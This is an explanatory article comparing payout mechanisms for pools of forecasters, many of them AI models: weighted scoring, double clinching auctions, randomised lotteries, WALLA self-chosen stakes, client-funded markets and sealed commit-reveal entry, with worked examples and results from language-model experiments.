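| Distribution of stakes | Forecasters with a profitable lie | Their average stake | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal (a fifth of people hold 80% of the money) | 0.07% | 118.8 | 1.55 |
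| Moderately unequal | Under 0.01% | 5.76 | 0.03 |
| Equal | None found | – | – |

When stakes were very unequal, 55 of the 82,150 forecasters tested could have gained by lying. Nearly all the potential gains were for forecasters with enormous stakes, and amounted to only 1% to 2% of those stakes. Their best lies differed from their beliefs by an average of 4.4 percentage points.

Small pools did much worse. When Freeman and Pennock drew groups of ten from the same data, about 10% of forecasters could have profited by lying. In groups of 50, fewer than 2% could. Unequal stakes made little difference to these rates. Freeman and Pennock suggest that in a small group, a large bettor has more chances to manipulate the price but also stops small bettors from doing so.

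These figures are too high for a sealed pool because they assume full knowledge, whereas a would-be liar in a sealed pool risks overshooting. However, the test counted only lies that increase profit. It left out the many false reports that cost nothing because they stay on the same side of the price, and an operator with careless or overconfident software would have no financial reason to correct those.

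### Many small participants or a few large ones

Freeman and Pennock also proved that the pool is *incentive compatible in the large*, a standard that the economists Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish introduced. It requires that honesty give the highest expected payoff in the limit as the number of participants grows. The pool meets this standard because a lie can raise a forecaster's expected payoff only by changing the price, and each forecaster's influence on the price shrinks towards zero as others join.

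The proof assumes that the other forecasters' reports are independent draws from one distribution, and that no stake is more than a fixed multiple of any other. A pool of AI forecasters can easily violate both assumptions if a few companies supply most of the money, however many accounts each company runs.

The worst case is a participant that holds most of the money. Under the price rule, if its share of the money is s, its own report becomes the price whenever that report is between 1 − s and s. That range is 0.4 to 0.6 for a participant with 60% of the money and 0.1 to 0.9 for one with 90%. An honest forecaster that sets the price bets at odds it considers fair, so it expects to earn nothing.

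Suppose a company stakes 9 dollars and believes the probability is 0.5, while ten small forecasters stake 10 cents each and report 0.7. If the company honestly reports 0.5, the price is 0.5 and its expected profit is zero. If it reports 0.69, the price rises to 0.69, and it can bet against the small forecasters on much better terms, with an expected profit of 28 cents on a bet of 45 cents. The organiser's report from the company is then 19 percentage points away from what the company believes. Under weighted scoring, the company would expect a profit of only 3.6 cents, but it would get that by reporting 0.5.

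Lying is still risky. If the company misjudged the others and reported 0.75, it would end up betting 3 dollars on yes, with an expected loss of a dollar. This risk protects the organiser when the company knows little about the small forecasters, but it offers less protection when they run familiar models whose answers the company can predict.

### Selling the bets by auction

The *double clinching auction* gives up some trade to keep honest reporting optimal. It sells contracts that pay a dollar if the event happens and contracts that pay a dollar if it doesn't.

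1. The organiser uses the reports and stakes to calculate how many pairs of contracts to sell. It chooses the largest number for which the lowest selling prices in the two auctions add up to at least a dollar. Only one contract in each pair pays out, so the organiser cannot lose.
2. In the auction for yes contracts, the price rises from zero. Each forecaster wants as many contracts as its remaining stake can buy, and drops out when the price reaches its report.
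3. Whenever everyone else together wants fewer contracts than are left, a forecaster "clinches" the difference, which means that it buys those contracts at the current price.
4. The auction for no contracts works the same way, except that a forecaster drops out when the price reaches 1 minus its report.

In the example from the start, with reports of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the organiser sells two pairs. In the yes auction, the forecaster at 0.5 drops out when the price reaches 0.5, and the one at 0.7 buys both contracts for a total of one dollar. In the no auction, the forecasters at 0.1 and 0.2 buy gradually as the price rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The one at 0.2 then drops out, and the one at 0.1 buys the rest.

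Each cell below gives a forecaster's payoff in dollars if the event happens, then if it doesn't.

| Report | Weighted scores | Parimutuel consensus | Double clinching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.36 / +0.19 | −1.00 / +1.00 | −1.00 / +0.39 |
| 0.2 | −0.19 / +0.16 | −1.00 / +1.00 | −0.37 / +0.24 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 / −0.05 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.36 / −0.29 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
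| Organiser | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | +0.37 / +0.37 |

Honesty is optimal because, for a given number of contracts, a report only determines when the forecaster drops out. A forecaster that leaves too early misses contracts that cost less than it thinks they are worth, and one that stays too long overpays. A false report can also increase the number of pairs on sale, but Freeman and colleagues proved that a forecaster that does this pays at least as much for its contracts as it believes they are worth.

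Freeman ran the auction on the same football forecasts. The table shows the sum of each forecaster's worst-case loss, as a percentage of all stakes.

| Design | Very unequal stakes | Equal stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Parimutuel consensus | 94% | 97% |
| Double clinching | 80% | 97% |
| No-arbitrage rule | 20% | 21% |
| Weighted scores | 16% | 17% |

When stakes were very unequal, forecasters expected, based on their own beliefs, to gain almost three times as much in total from the auction as from weighted scores. The organiser kept about 4% of the money staked, compared with 0.2% when stakes were equal. The advantage was smaller in small pools, but even with five forecasters the auction put about twice as much money at risk as weighted scores did.

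The auction also discourages forecasters from declaring a larger stake than they can afford to lose, because any forecaster might lose everything it declares. Under weighted scores, declaring such a stake can be safe.

However, honesty is only weakly optimal. In the example, the forecaster at 0.1 would have received the same payoff for any report below 0.2. Freeman argues that for every dishonest report, some set of rival reports would give it a lower payoff than an honest one, so a forecaster that is unsure enough about its rivals does best by being honest. The auction also handles only yes-or-no questions, and nobody has proved how close it comes to Pareto optimality in general.

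The auction allows no bets with fewer than four forecasters, which gives a forecaster a reason to split its stake across several accounts. Chen and colleagues list the auction as sybilproof in their work on randomised wagering, meaning that forecasters gain nothing by splitting, but the published rules imply an exception. Suppose three forecasters stake a dollar each and believe the probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. With one account each, they all get their money back. If the one at 0.9 splits its dollar equally between two accounts and makes the same report from both, the auction goes ahead and that forecaster expects to make about 18 cents. An organiser with only a few AI participants would have to check who owns each account.

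### Leaving part of the payoff to chance

The impossibility theorem applies only to pools where the reports, stakes and outcome fully determine the payoffs. Chen and colleagues avoid it by adding randomness. Their simplest design is the lottery described earlier, which turns weighted-score returns into tickets for the whole pool.

The lottery keeps the other three properties of weighted scoring. It also counts as Pareto optimal, because anyone might lose their whole stake in the draw, so nobody has money safely left over for a side bet. But expected payoffs are the same as under weighted scoring, so the lottery doesn't give an operator any more reason to pay for research.

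The lottery makes skill much harder to see in the results. In the four-person pool, if the true probability is 0.7, the forecaster who reported it expects to make 16 cents per question under either rule. If the same pool were repeated on independent questions, that forecaster's expected total profit would reach two standard deviations after about 14 questions under weighted scores, but only after about 500 under the lottery. An AI operator may answer that many questions, but it needs enough money to survive the losing streaks, and an organiser that wants to spot good forecasters should look at their scores instead of their winnings.

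Chen and colleagues suggest reducing the variance by choosing at random between the lottery and ordinary weighted scoring. The mixture still passes their test for Pareto optimality, even if the organiser holds the lottery on only one question in a hundred. On the other 99, the organiser returns most of every stake as usual, so passing the test doesn't guarantee that much money will change hands.

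Their other design adds noise to the outcome:

1. The organiser divides the forecasters into random pairs, with one group of three if the number is odd.
2. For each forecaster, it generates a *surrogate outcome*, which is the true outcome reversed with some probability e below one half.
3. It scores the forecaster's report against the surrogate outcome and corrects for the possible reversal. The corrected score is [(1 − e) × score for the surrogate outcome − e × score for the opposite outcome] ÷ (1 − 2e).
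4. It applies weighted scoring to the corrected scores within each group, having set e as high as it can without making anyone lose more than its stake.

The correction makes the average score equal to the ordinary score. For example, a report of 0.7 normally has a Brier score of 0.91 if the event happens. If e is 0.25, the corrected score is 1.11 three times in four and 0.31 otherwise, which averages 0.91. Honest reporting therefore remains strictly optimal, but the scores vary more, which puts more money at risk.

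The noise can be large. If forecasters at 0.7 and 0.1 stake a dollar each and are paired, the rule sets e to about 0.34, so the organiser scores each of them against the wrong outcome about a third of the time. With equal stakes, pairing also roughly halves the expected profit from accuracy, because a forecaster's score is multiplied by one half in a pair but by close to 1 in a large pool.

In simulations by Chen and colleagues, payoffs varied much less under this design than under the lottery, and accurate forecasters were more likely to avoid a loss. More money changed hands than under weighted scores in every setting tested, and more than in the double clinching auction when there were few forecasters. The design works with as few as two participants, so it suits a small group of AI companies better than the auction does. The same correction lets an organiser pay out on an unreliable answer,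 such as a preliminary official figure, if the organiser knows how often such answers are wrong.

Both random designs require forecasters to trust the draw. An organiser that can choose the winning ticket or the reversed outcomes can direct the money to anyone it likes, so the draw needs a source of randomness that participants can check themselves.

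## Letting AI models set their own stakes

Under weighted scoring, the size of a model's stake reveals almost nothing about how good its information is, even though a model with better information about a question could stake more on it. Stakes are therefore a poor guide for an organiser deciding how much weight to give each model when combining their forecasts.

Suppose the other participants have staked $10, and a forecaster expects its score to be 0.2 above their stake-weighted average. Under weighted scoring, its expected profit is $0.18 if it stakes $1, $1.00 if it stakes $10, and $1.82 if it stakes $100. Each extra dollar staked raises expected profit, though by less than the one before, so a risk-neutral forecaster should stake all it can. If it expected an advantage of only 0.01, its expected profits would be a twentieth as large, but its best stake would be the same. A forecaster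 that expects to score below the others should stake nothing. The organiser can therefore learn from the stakes who expects to outscore the others and who has money, but not how large an advantage anyone expects.

### A charge that rises with the stake

Luo and colleagues designed a family of mechanisms called WALLA to make the stake informative. The payoff is

stake × (own score − leave-one-out baseline − c × stake)

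The baseline depends only on the other participants' reports and stakes. The organiser chooses c, a positive number, and a forecaster that stakes w dollars pays a charge of c × w², whatever its score.

A forecaster's report affects only its own score. That score is multiplied by a stake the forecaster knows, and neither the baseline nor the charge changes with the report. So under a proper scoring rule, an honest report is optimal for any positive stake, however the forecasters' beliefs are related. This holds even if the others' stakes carry information about the outcome. Under weighted scoring, such information can distort reports.

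For the stake, let A be the forecaster's *expected advantage*, meaning its expected score minus the expected baseline. Its expected payoff is wA − cw², which is highest when

stake = A ÷ 2c

If the expected advantage A is zero or negative, the best stake is zero. With c = 0.1, a forecaster with an expected advantage of 0.2 should stake 1 dollar, for an expected profit of 10 cents. With an advantage of 0.02, it should stake 10 cents, for an expected profit of a tenth of a cent. The best stake is now proportional to the expected advantage, so the organiser can use stakes as weights when averaging the reports.

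Choosing the wrong stake costs the forecaster c times the square of the error. In the first case, staking 1.50 dollars instead of 1 dollar lowers its expected profit from 10 cents to 7.5 cents. The charge works like a second Brier score, which rewards the forecaster for stating its expected advantage accurately.

Letting a forecaster choose its stake gives it no reason to lie about the probability, as long as it can cover its losses. At its best stake, it expects to make A² ÷ (4c), and an honest report makes A as large as possible. If it has only a fixed amount to lose, it may again gain by understating its confidence so that it can safely stake more.

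A forecaster can now also lose more than its stake. With c = 0.1, the optimal stake is never more than 5 dollars. A forecaster that staked 5 dollars, was certain and wrong, and faced a perfect baseline would lose 7.50 dollars, so the organiser would have to collect a deposit of up to one and a half times the stake.

### Choosing the baseline

Luo and colleagues offer two baselines. WALLA I uses the stake-weighted average of the other forecasters' scores, which is the same baseline as in weighted scoring once the forecaster's own score is removed from the average. WALLA II uses the score that the other forecasters' average report would have earned, as the no-arbitrage rule does.

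The choice can greatly change how much a forecaster should stake. In the earlier example, B believes 0.6, A has staked 1 dollar on 0.9, and C has staked 2 dollars on 0.3. With c = 0.1 and fixed beliefs, B's position is as follows.

| | WALLA I: average of scores | WALLA II: score of the average |
|---|---|---|
| B's expected advantage if honest | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| B's best stake | 45 cents | 5 cents |
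| B's expected profit | 2.0 cents | 0.03 cents |
| Largest sure profit from reporting 0.5 | 1.6 cents | None |

WALLA I rewards B for forecasting better than the typical participant, while WALLA II rewards B only for beating the others' combined forecast, which is 0.5 and already close to B's belief. Like the no-arbitrage rule, WALLA II prevents a single forecaster from making a sure profit but violates normality.

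Either baseline can produce misleading stakes if forecasters trust their own beliefs too much. Under WALLA II, the expected advantage of a forecaster with fixed beliefs is the squared gap between its belief and the others' average. A model that believes 0.95 when the others average 0.5 should therefore stake about a dollar, while one that believes 0.5 should stake nothing. The first model stakes a dollar whether it has found important evidence or made a mistake. Stakes are useful as weights only if models learn from their results when they tend to beat the pool.

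The formula also needs at least one other participant with a positive stake, because otherwise there is nothing to average. If one copy of a model has a useful document and the others know they don't, the others should all stake zero, which leaves the informed copy without a baseline. If all participants have the same forecast, nobody has an advantage, so everyone's best stake is zero and the organiser has no weights. The organiser could avoid both problems by entering its own forecast with a small stake.

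### What the organiser can lose

WALLA isn't budget balanced. Removing a forecaster's own score from the average makes its gain or loss larger, especially if its stake is a large part of the pool. When forecasters with large stakes do well, the winners can therefore gain more than the losers lose.

Suppose X stakes $3 and is certain and right, while Y stakes $1 and is certain and wrong. With c = 0.1, X gains $2.10 and Y loses $1.10, so the organiser pays $1. If X had been wrong and Y right, X would have lost $3.90, Y would have gained $0.90 and the organiser would have kept $3.

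Luo and colleagues proved that with scores between 0 and 1, the organiser loses at most 1/(4c) on a question, regardless of the number of participants or the size of their stakes. With c = 0.1, the limit is 2.50 dollars. The loss comes close to this if one forecaster stakes 5 dollars and is certain of the correct outcome, while the rest stake almost nothing and are certain of a wrong one.

This limit also determines how much the pool can pay for accuracy. A forecaster's expected profit, A² ÷ 4c, equals A² times the organiser's largest possible loss. If the organiser is willing to risk 1,000 dollars on a question, a forecaster with an expected advantage of 0.05 should stake 100 dollars and expect to make 2.50 dollars. Raising c lowers the organiser's largest possible loss but reduces stakes and profits in the same proportion.

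Each forecaster can choose to stake nothing, so none of them expects a loss. If they all judge their advantages correctly, the organiser should expect to lose money, because it must pay for whatever profits they expect. This subsidy is how WALLA can attract forecasters who are too sophisticated to join a zero-sum bet.

### Teaching models when to stake

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, and two medical models, Aloe and BioMistral. They left the models unchanged and took each model's reports from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. For each model, they trained a small neural network to choose the stake. Its input was the model's *hidden state*, the internal numbers the model computes after reading a question.

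After each question, a participant can work out from its own payoff what its best stake would have been. Dividing the payoff by the stake and adding c times the stake gives the gap between its score and the baseline. Participants don't have to reveal their reports, documents or hidden states to each other. All the stake networks learned at the same time, so each had to adjust to changes in the others. Luo and colleagues then fixed the networks and tested them on new questions, repeating each experiment five times.

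In the first experiment, 4, 8 or 12 copies of Aloe answered yes-or-no questions about medical research. For each question, one randomly chosen copy received the abstract of the relevant paper. On its own, Aloe was right 88% of the time with the abstract and 63% without it.

The table shows the percentage chance that each method gave a higher probability to a random question whose answer was yes than to a random question whose answer was no. Guessing would score 50. The last column is for a centrally trained router, a program that chooses which model to rely on. This router could read the private abstracts.

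| Copies | Equal weights | WALLA I | WALLA II | Central router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.3 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 64.9 | 84.5 | 79.9 | 82.2 |
| 12 | 63.1 | 82.1 | 78.7 | 82.5 |

WALLA nearly matched the router without access to anyone's documents, but its probabilities became less accurate as uninformed copies joined. For each question, Luo and colleagues compared the squared error of the combined forecast with that of the best single copy. Under WALLA I, the average gap rose from 5.2 points with 4 copies to 12.1 with 12. Under a central method that trained one network on all the copies' hidden states, the gap rose only from 3.3 to 3.7.

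A second test used artificial questions in which the evidence should make a model less confident. Without the evidence, the correct probability was 0.1 or 0.9, and the evidence moved it towards one half. Weighting copies by their apparent confidence therefore favoured the uninformed ones. WALLA gave the informed copy the largest stake on every question, but the average error of the combined probability grew from 9 percentage points with 4 copies to 24 with 12. With equal weights, the errors were 33 and 41 points. WALLA's error probably grew because the small stakes of the eleven uninformed copies add up, even when the informed copy has the largest stake.

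The other experiments combined all four models. The stake networks were trained on medical exam questions and general-knowledge questions. The school science questions tested whether the general-knowledge training carried over to a new set of questions. In the last two rows, one model received the relevant abstract, and in the final row a second model also received an irrelevant one. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

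| Questions | Equal weights | WALLA I | WALLA I, calibrated models | Central weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 76.5 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 82.7 |
| General knowledge | 85.2 | 86.8 | 87.7 | 87.1 |
| School science | 87.4 | 89.9 | 89.6 | 90.4 |
| Medical research, one abstract | 76.5 | 82.1 | 86.2 | 84.8 |
| Medical research, one useful and one irrelevant abstract | 74.6 | 81.2 | 87.2 | 84.4 |

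Self-chosen stakes always beat equal weights. However, Gemma 2 alone scored 87.2% on general knowledge and 90.4% on school science, slightly more than WALLA I did with the uncalibrated models.

*Calibration* means adjusting a model's probabilities so that, for example, answers it gives a 70% chance of being right are right about 70% of the time. It helped most on the medical research questions, where a model has to judge whether its document is useful. Luo and colleagues report no central weights for calibrated models, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

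On the medical exams, calibrating the individual models helped the combined forecast answer more questions correctly but raised its calibration error from 7.6 to 10.6 percentage points. The central method's error was 2.2 points. Averaging probably contributed to the combined forecast's error. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (Raja, Pinson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a weighted average of probability forecasts tends to be underconfident. When Luo and colleagues instead used a weighted geometric mean of the uncalibrated models' reports, the error fell to 2.1 points and accuracy slipped only from 81.2% to 80.3%. An organiser that wants usable probabilities should therefore choose the averaging method as carefully as the payout rule.

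### What the models were not free to do

The agents learned only how much to stake. Their reports came directly from the models, so no agent could learn to misreport for a higher payoff. The agents also couldn't open extra accounts or collude. The experiments show that stakes can be useful weights when reports are honest, but the argument for honest reporting still depends on the proofs.

Luo and colleagues also gave the agents unusually good conditions for learning. The medical exam collection has about 183,000 questions with known answers, and they used 80% of each collection for training. A pool on elections or company results might resolve a few hundred questions a year. An operator who rents a model through a commercial service also usually can't see the model's hidden states. Luo and colleagues suggest that such models might learn to estimate their advantage from past results included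 in the prompt, but they did not test this.

The results also raise doubts about whether operators would stay. If stakes are in dollars, all four models lost money on general knowledge, averaging 0.3 to 0.7 cents a question on average stakes of 5 to 16 cents. For Aloe and BioMistral, the loss was larger than the margin of error. On the medical exams, the two strongest models made about a quarter of a cent a question and the other two lost money. Calibrating Gemma 2 cut its loss there from 0.93 to 0.45 cents a question but didn't make it profitable.

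The training method may explain some of these losses. It trained each network to predict the stake that would have been best in hindsight, which is zero whenever the model scored below the baseline. A model that is equally likely to score 0.4 above or 0.4 below the baseline has an expected advantage of zero, so it should stake nothing. With c = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, its best stake in hindsight is 40 cents when it scores above the baseline and zero when it scores below. The network learns to stake the average, 20 cents, and the model loses an average of 2 cents a question. Luo and colleagues note that their method pushes stakes towards zero less strongly than minimising regret would, which encourages models to keep participating. An operator that trained directly for profit would stake less, which would change the organiser's weights.

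### Splitting a stake reduces the charge

Because the charge depends on the square of each account's stake, an operator who splits a stake evenly between two accounts halves the total charge. Luo and colleagues treat each account as a separate forecaster, so their theorems do not cover an operator with several accounts, but the effect follows directly from the formula.

Take the forecaster from the start, with an expected advantage of 0.2 over others who have staked 10 dollars, and let c = 0.1. With one account and a stake of 1 dollar, it expects to make 10 cents. Now suppose it stakes 50 cents from each of two accounts that submit the same report. Under WALLA I, each account's baseline includes its twin, which lowers its expected advantage to 0.2 × 10 ÷ 10.5, or about 0.19. Each account expects

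0.5 × 0.19 − 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.07

so the two together expect about 14 cents. Splitting also gives a gain under WALLA II. If the advantage of 0.2 comes from disagreeing with the others' average report, the two accounts expect about 13 cents.

The operator can do better still by staking more in total. The next table gives its best choice under WALLA I, assuming the others don't change their stakes.

| Accounts | Best total stake | Expected profit | Share of the weight in the combined forecast |
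|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $0.10 | 9% |
| 2 | $1.70 | $0.17 | 15% |
| 10 | $4.85 | $0.44 | 33% |
| 100 | $15.53 | $0.98 | 61% |

With a very large number of accounts, the charge disappears and the operator faces weighted scoring again, where it should stake all it can. Its weight in the forecast then depends on how many accounts it has and how much money it can spread across them. The organiser's loss is still limited, but the stakes no longer measure expected advantage.

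A trade-off of this kind is hard to avoid. Lambert and colleagues proved a uniqueness theorem for the Brier version of weighted scoring, so a substantially different rule must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions. WALLA's charge violates two of them, sybilproofness and the condition that multiplying every stake by the same number leaves the shares unchanged.

The organiser could apply the charge to each operator's total stake and leave the operator's other accounts out of its baselines. That removes the gain from splitting, but only if the organiser knows who owns each account.

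Another option is to keep weighted scoring and charge a flat percentage of each stake. Splitting a stake gains nothing, because the total fee stays the same. If the fee is 10% and the others stake 10 dollars in total, a forecaster with an expected advantage of 0.2 should stake about 4.14 dollars, and one with an advantage of 0.11 should stake about 49 cents. But a forecaster with an advantage below 0.1 should stay out. Reports can also again be distorted if the total staked carries information about the outcome. And the best stake depends on what the others stake, which forecasters would have to guess.

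### When a client pays for the forecast

WALLA's organiser may have to cover a loss without knowing whether the forecast was worth it. Raja and colleagues propose charging a client who wants to improve a forecast it already has, such as a wind farm predicting its output. The client submits its own forecast and offers a price for improvement. Sellers submit reports and stakes, and the organiser gives the client a stake-weighted combination. If this scores better than the client's own forecast, the client pays an agreed amount, U. A seller then receives

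weighted-score payoff + U × (its stake × its score) ÷ (the sum of stake × score over all eligible sellers)

Only sellers who beat the client's own forecast are eligible for the second part. All the money goes to the sellers, so the organiser neither gains nor loses.

In one of Raja and colleagues' examples, three sellers stake 100 each and score 0.943, 0.845 and 0.483. The client's own forecast scores 0.5, so the third seller, who scored lower, gets none of the client's payment. The sellers' profits are 546, 481 and −27. About 527 of the first seller's 546 comes from the client's payment, and only 19 from the contest for the stakes.

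That is a problem because only the contest for the stakes is fully truthful. Raja and colleagues call the whole mechanism "conditionally truthful", arguing that a seller doesn't have enough information or influence to exploit the client's payment. But a seller may need little of either to do so. Suppose the client reports 0.5 and will pay 10 dollars for any improvement. Two sellers each stake a dollar and believe the probability is 0.6. If both report 0.6, they share the 10 dollars when the event happens and get nothing from the client when it doesn't.

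If one of them reports 1 instead, its share rises from 5.00 to 5.43 dollars when the event happens. The client still pays it nothing when the event doesn't happen, so exaggerating never reduces what it gets from the client. On average, the false report loses the seller 8 cents in the contest for the stakes but gains it 26 cents from the client. An organiser could reduce this temptation by keeping the client's payment small relative to the stakes, though sellers would then have less reason to take part.

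Stakes in this market have the same weakness as in weighted scoring. Raja and colleagues prove that a seller with a positive expected profit can increase it by staking more, and they suggest upper and lower limits on stakes. Under these limits, the best stake is usually the upper limit. Their proof of sybilproofness covers only accounts with identical reports, and a limit on each account's stake again gives operators a reason to open more accounts.

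Numerai already lets model owners choose their stakes. Numerai's *Staking* describes how participants lock up tokens behind a model, after which the company adds tokens or destroys some according to the model's scores. For the company's cryptocurrency contest, Numerai's *ステーキング*, the Japanese staking guide, gives a payout of

stake × payout factor × (correlation score + 2 × contribution score)

with a limit of 5% of the stake per round. The contribution score is meant to measure what a model adds to the combined forecast. If the payout factor doesn't depend on a participant's own stake, the payout is proportional to that stake, so the best choice is again all or nothing.

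### Weighting forecasters by their record

Stakes can reflect past performance without models having to judge their own advantage. In an appendix, Luo and colleagues consider honest models that stake their whole budget on each question. Each model's budget is multiplied by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, then divided by the pool's combined probability for that outcome. If two models start with 50 cents each and give the actual outcome probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the pool's probability is 0.6, and their budgets become 67 and 33 cents.

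This is Bayes' rule applied to which model is right, with each model's budget becoming the organiser's updated confidence in it. The pool's total logarithmic loss can exceed that of the best single model by at most ln(1/w), where w is that model's starting share of the total budget. With ten equally funded models, this is about 2.3, however many questions there are. But the score in this scheme is linear in the report, so it is not proper. A risk-neutral model with a small budget should exaggerate its forecast to 0 or 1, so the organiser gets this guarantee only if the models are honest for some other reason.

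*Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (Vitali and Pinson, 2025) describes a market without stakes. A client pays a fixed fee for each session, and the organiser learns how to weight a fixed group of sellers from their past forecasts. Sellers may miss sessions, in which case the organiser adjusts the other sellers' weights using what it has learned about how the forecasts substitute for each other.

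The organiser splits the fee into two parts. One part rewards accuracy in the current session, and the other rewards a long-term score that counts recent sessions more heavily. In both, each of the N sellers present receives

(1 ÷ N) × (1 + own score − average score of the others present)

An absent seller receives nothing and scores zero for the session, which lowers its long-term score. Long-term scores start at zero, so a few good sessions can't earn a high long-term reward. Sellers can't lose money. Honest reports are optimal if sellers are risk-neutral and each seller's reports and attendance are independent of the other sellers'.

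Vitali and Pinson tested the market on the output of Belgium's offshore wind farms from March to December 2025. Nine forecasting models acted as sellers, using three sources of weather data and three methods. For the median forecast, the combined forecast had an average loss of 77.9 megawatts when no forecasts were missing, compared with 82.4 for the best single model. The loss rose to 79.2 with a quarter of forecasts missing at random and 81.1 with half missing. With three quarters missing it was 85.9, worse than the best single model.

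The weights worked better than the rewards. Over the ten months, the worst-paid seller earned only 1% less than the best-paid (about £3,355 against £3,389), even though its median forecast had a 22% higher loss. Scores were all close to 1, so the sellers split nearly all the fee equally, and an operator would have had little reason to improve its model.

One seller had large weights in the combined forecast but ranked eighth of nine in total reward, because the market paid for accuracy rather than for what a seller added to the others' forecasts. Vitali and Pinson attribute this to the theorem behind weighted scoring, which requires a separate term for each seller's score. A seller's contribution, however, depends on what the others have already supplied. WALLA II comes closer to paying for contributions, but doing so sacrifices normality.

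Extra accounts would be far more profitable here than under WALLA. Each of the nine sellers receives about £11 of a £100 fee. A seller that entered the same forecasts from a second account would collect two shares of ten, or about £20, without putting any money at risk. Vitali and Pinson assume that each seller has one identity and that sellers do not collude, and leave both problems to future work. A fixed list of sellers makes the first assumption easier to enforce, if the client checks who is behind each name before the market opens.

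## Deciding when forecasts may enter and what early entry earns

An organiser with a question about next month's election has three basic options for accepting forecasts. It can keep every report sealed until entry closes, let forecasters enter over several weeks and show each report as it arrives, or run an open pool in which earlier entrants get a larger share of the winnings.

Organisers usually want forecasts early, since a forecast that arrives an hour before the result is rarely much use. But an ordinary pari-mutuel pool gives bettors little reason to bet early. Pennock (2004), in *A Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Market for Hedging, Wagering, and Information Aggregation*, points out that every dollar on the winning side earns the same return, whenever the bettor placed it. A bettor who waits loses nothing and may learn more about both the event and the final odds.

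### When bettors hurry and when they wait

Even so, people bet a lot of money early at racetracks. *The Timing of Parimutuel Bets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) explains this with a model of a two-horse race. Outsiders bet fixed amounts for fun. Insiders bet for profit, watch the running totals and cannot cancel a bet. When the insiders bet depends on how large they are and whether they share the same information.

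Large insiders who all have the same information tend to bet early. Suppose outsiders have bet 100 dollars on each of two horses, the track takes no commission, and two insiders both know that horse A wins with probability 0.7. If the insiders bet at the same time, each does best to bet about 41 dollars on A and expects to make 3.51 dollars. If one bets first, it can bet 57 dollars and expect to make 3.75. That bet worsens the odds for the other insider, who then bets only 35 dollars and expects to make 2.29. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that with any number of such insiders, either all of them or all but one bet in the first period.

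Small insiders with private information wait to bet. Each is too small to affect the odds alone, but an early bet on horse A could signal to others that A is a good bet. If they then backed A too, they would lower its return for everyone, including the insider who bet first. The model always has an equilibrium in which all the insiders wait until the last period. It is the only equilibrium if someone with no private information would find neither horse worth backing.

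Because the insiders all bet at once, they cannot learn from each other. In one of the paper's examples, outsiders bet as much on each horse as all the insiders together have to bet, and the track keeps 15%. The formulas imply that an insider bets on a horse only if they put its probability of winning above about 0.68, and that about 58% of the money ends up on the winner. Someone who understood the model could identify the winner from the final totals, but only after betting has closed, and the odds suggest a close race.

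Under weighted scoring, staking early doesn't lead rivals to stake less, because a forecaster that expects to outscore the others earns more by staking more, however much they have already staked. This removes the reason to enter early. Forecasters still have a reason to wait, because an early report gives away information.

### What the last entrant gains in an open pool

If a weighted-score pool displays its reports and stakes, the last entrant can submit the stake-weighted average of the other reports and collect the sure profit described earlier whenever those reports differ. A program with no information about any question could do this on every question, and its profit would come from the forecasters who did the research.

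The no-arbitrage rule removes the sure profit, but the last entrant still has better information. Suppose two forecasters start from a probability of 0.5, and each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors. The first reports 0.7 or 0.3. The second sees that report, combines it with its own clue, and reports 0.84 or 0.16 if the clues agree and 0.5 if they don't. If each stakes a dollar and both reports are sealed, each expects to break even. In the open pool, the second expects to make 1.4 cents and the first to lose 1.4 cents, so neither wants to go first.

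A forecaster that does go first may have a reason to lie. Suppose the clues are right 90% of the time, and the first forecaster's clue points to yes. If it honestly reports 0.9, it expects to lose 1.8 cents. If it reports 0.99 and the second forecaster believes it, the first expects to lose only 0.6 cents. The exaggeration lowers the first forecaster's score a little, but it lowers the second's more, because the second trusts the first report even when its own clue points to no.

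Changing the baseline doesn't solve this. Luo and colleagues prove that with a leave-one-out baseline, a forecaster that revises its belief after seeing others' reports still does best by reporting the revised belief, so the last entrant has an incentive to report honestly. But in their model each agent reports once, using only the question and its own private information. When later forecasters react to earlier reports, an early report changes the baseline. In the example with 90% clues, reporting 0.99 would raise the first forecaster's expected payoff under WALLA I by 2.3 cents per dollar staked.

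This is one reason Chen and colleagues give for preferring a single round of sealed bets to a continuous market, where traders may misrepresent what they know to profit later. How often they do so depends on the market's rules and on how the traders' information is related. In a market scoring rule, an automated market that pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast, a later trader's accuracy doesn't reduce an earlier trader's payoff. A separate analysis by Chen et al. found that in such a market with no final round, honest trading is the only equilibrium if traders' clues are independent once the outcome is known. In *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013) found that when clues are related in another way, traders compete to delay revealing what they know.

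### Sealing reports until entry closes

If the running totals are hidden, forecasters can't learn from rivals by waiting. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, if the displayed totals lag by several periods, informed bettors all bet in those last periods before the pool closes, when they can no longer see each other's bets. Sealed entry extends the lag to the entire betting period.

A trusted organiser can simply keep the reports private. If participants don't trust it, they can use a commit-then-reveal procedure. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe one for a blockchain contest between AI forecasters:

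1. Before the deadline, each agent combines the round number, its forecasts and a random secret, and runs them through a hash function. It publishes the result, a short fingerprint that fixes the forecasts without showing them.
2. After the deadline, the agent publishes the forecasts and the secret. The contract recalculates the fingerprint and accepts the forecasts only if it matches.

Without the secret, a rival could uncover a forecast by calculating the fingerprint of every possible report and looking for a match. The contest accepts probabilities in steps of 0.01 percentage points, so a single question has only 10,001 possible reports.

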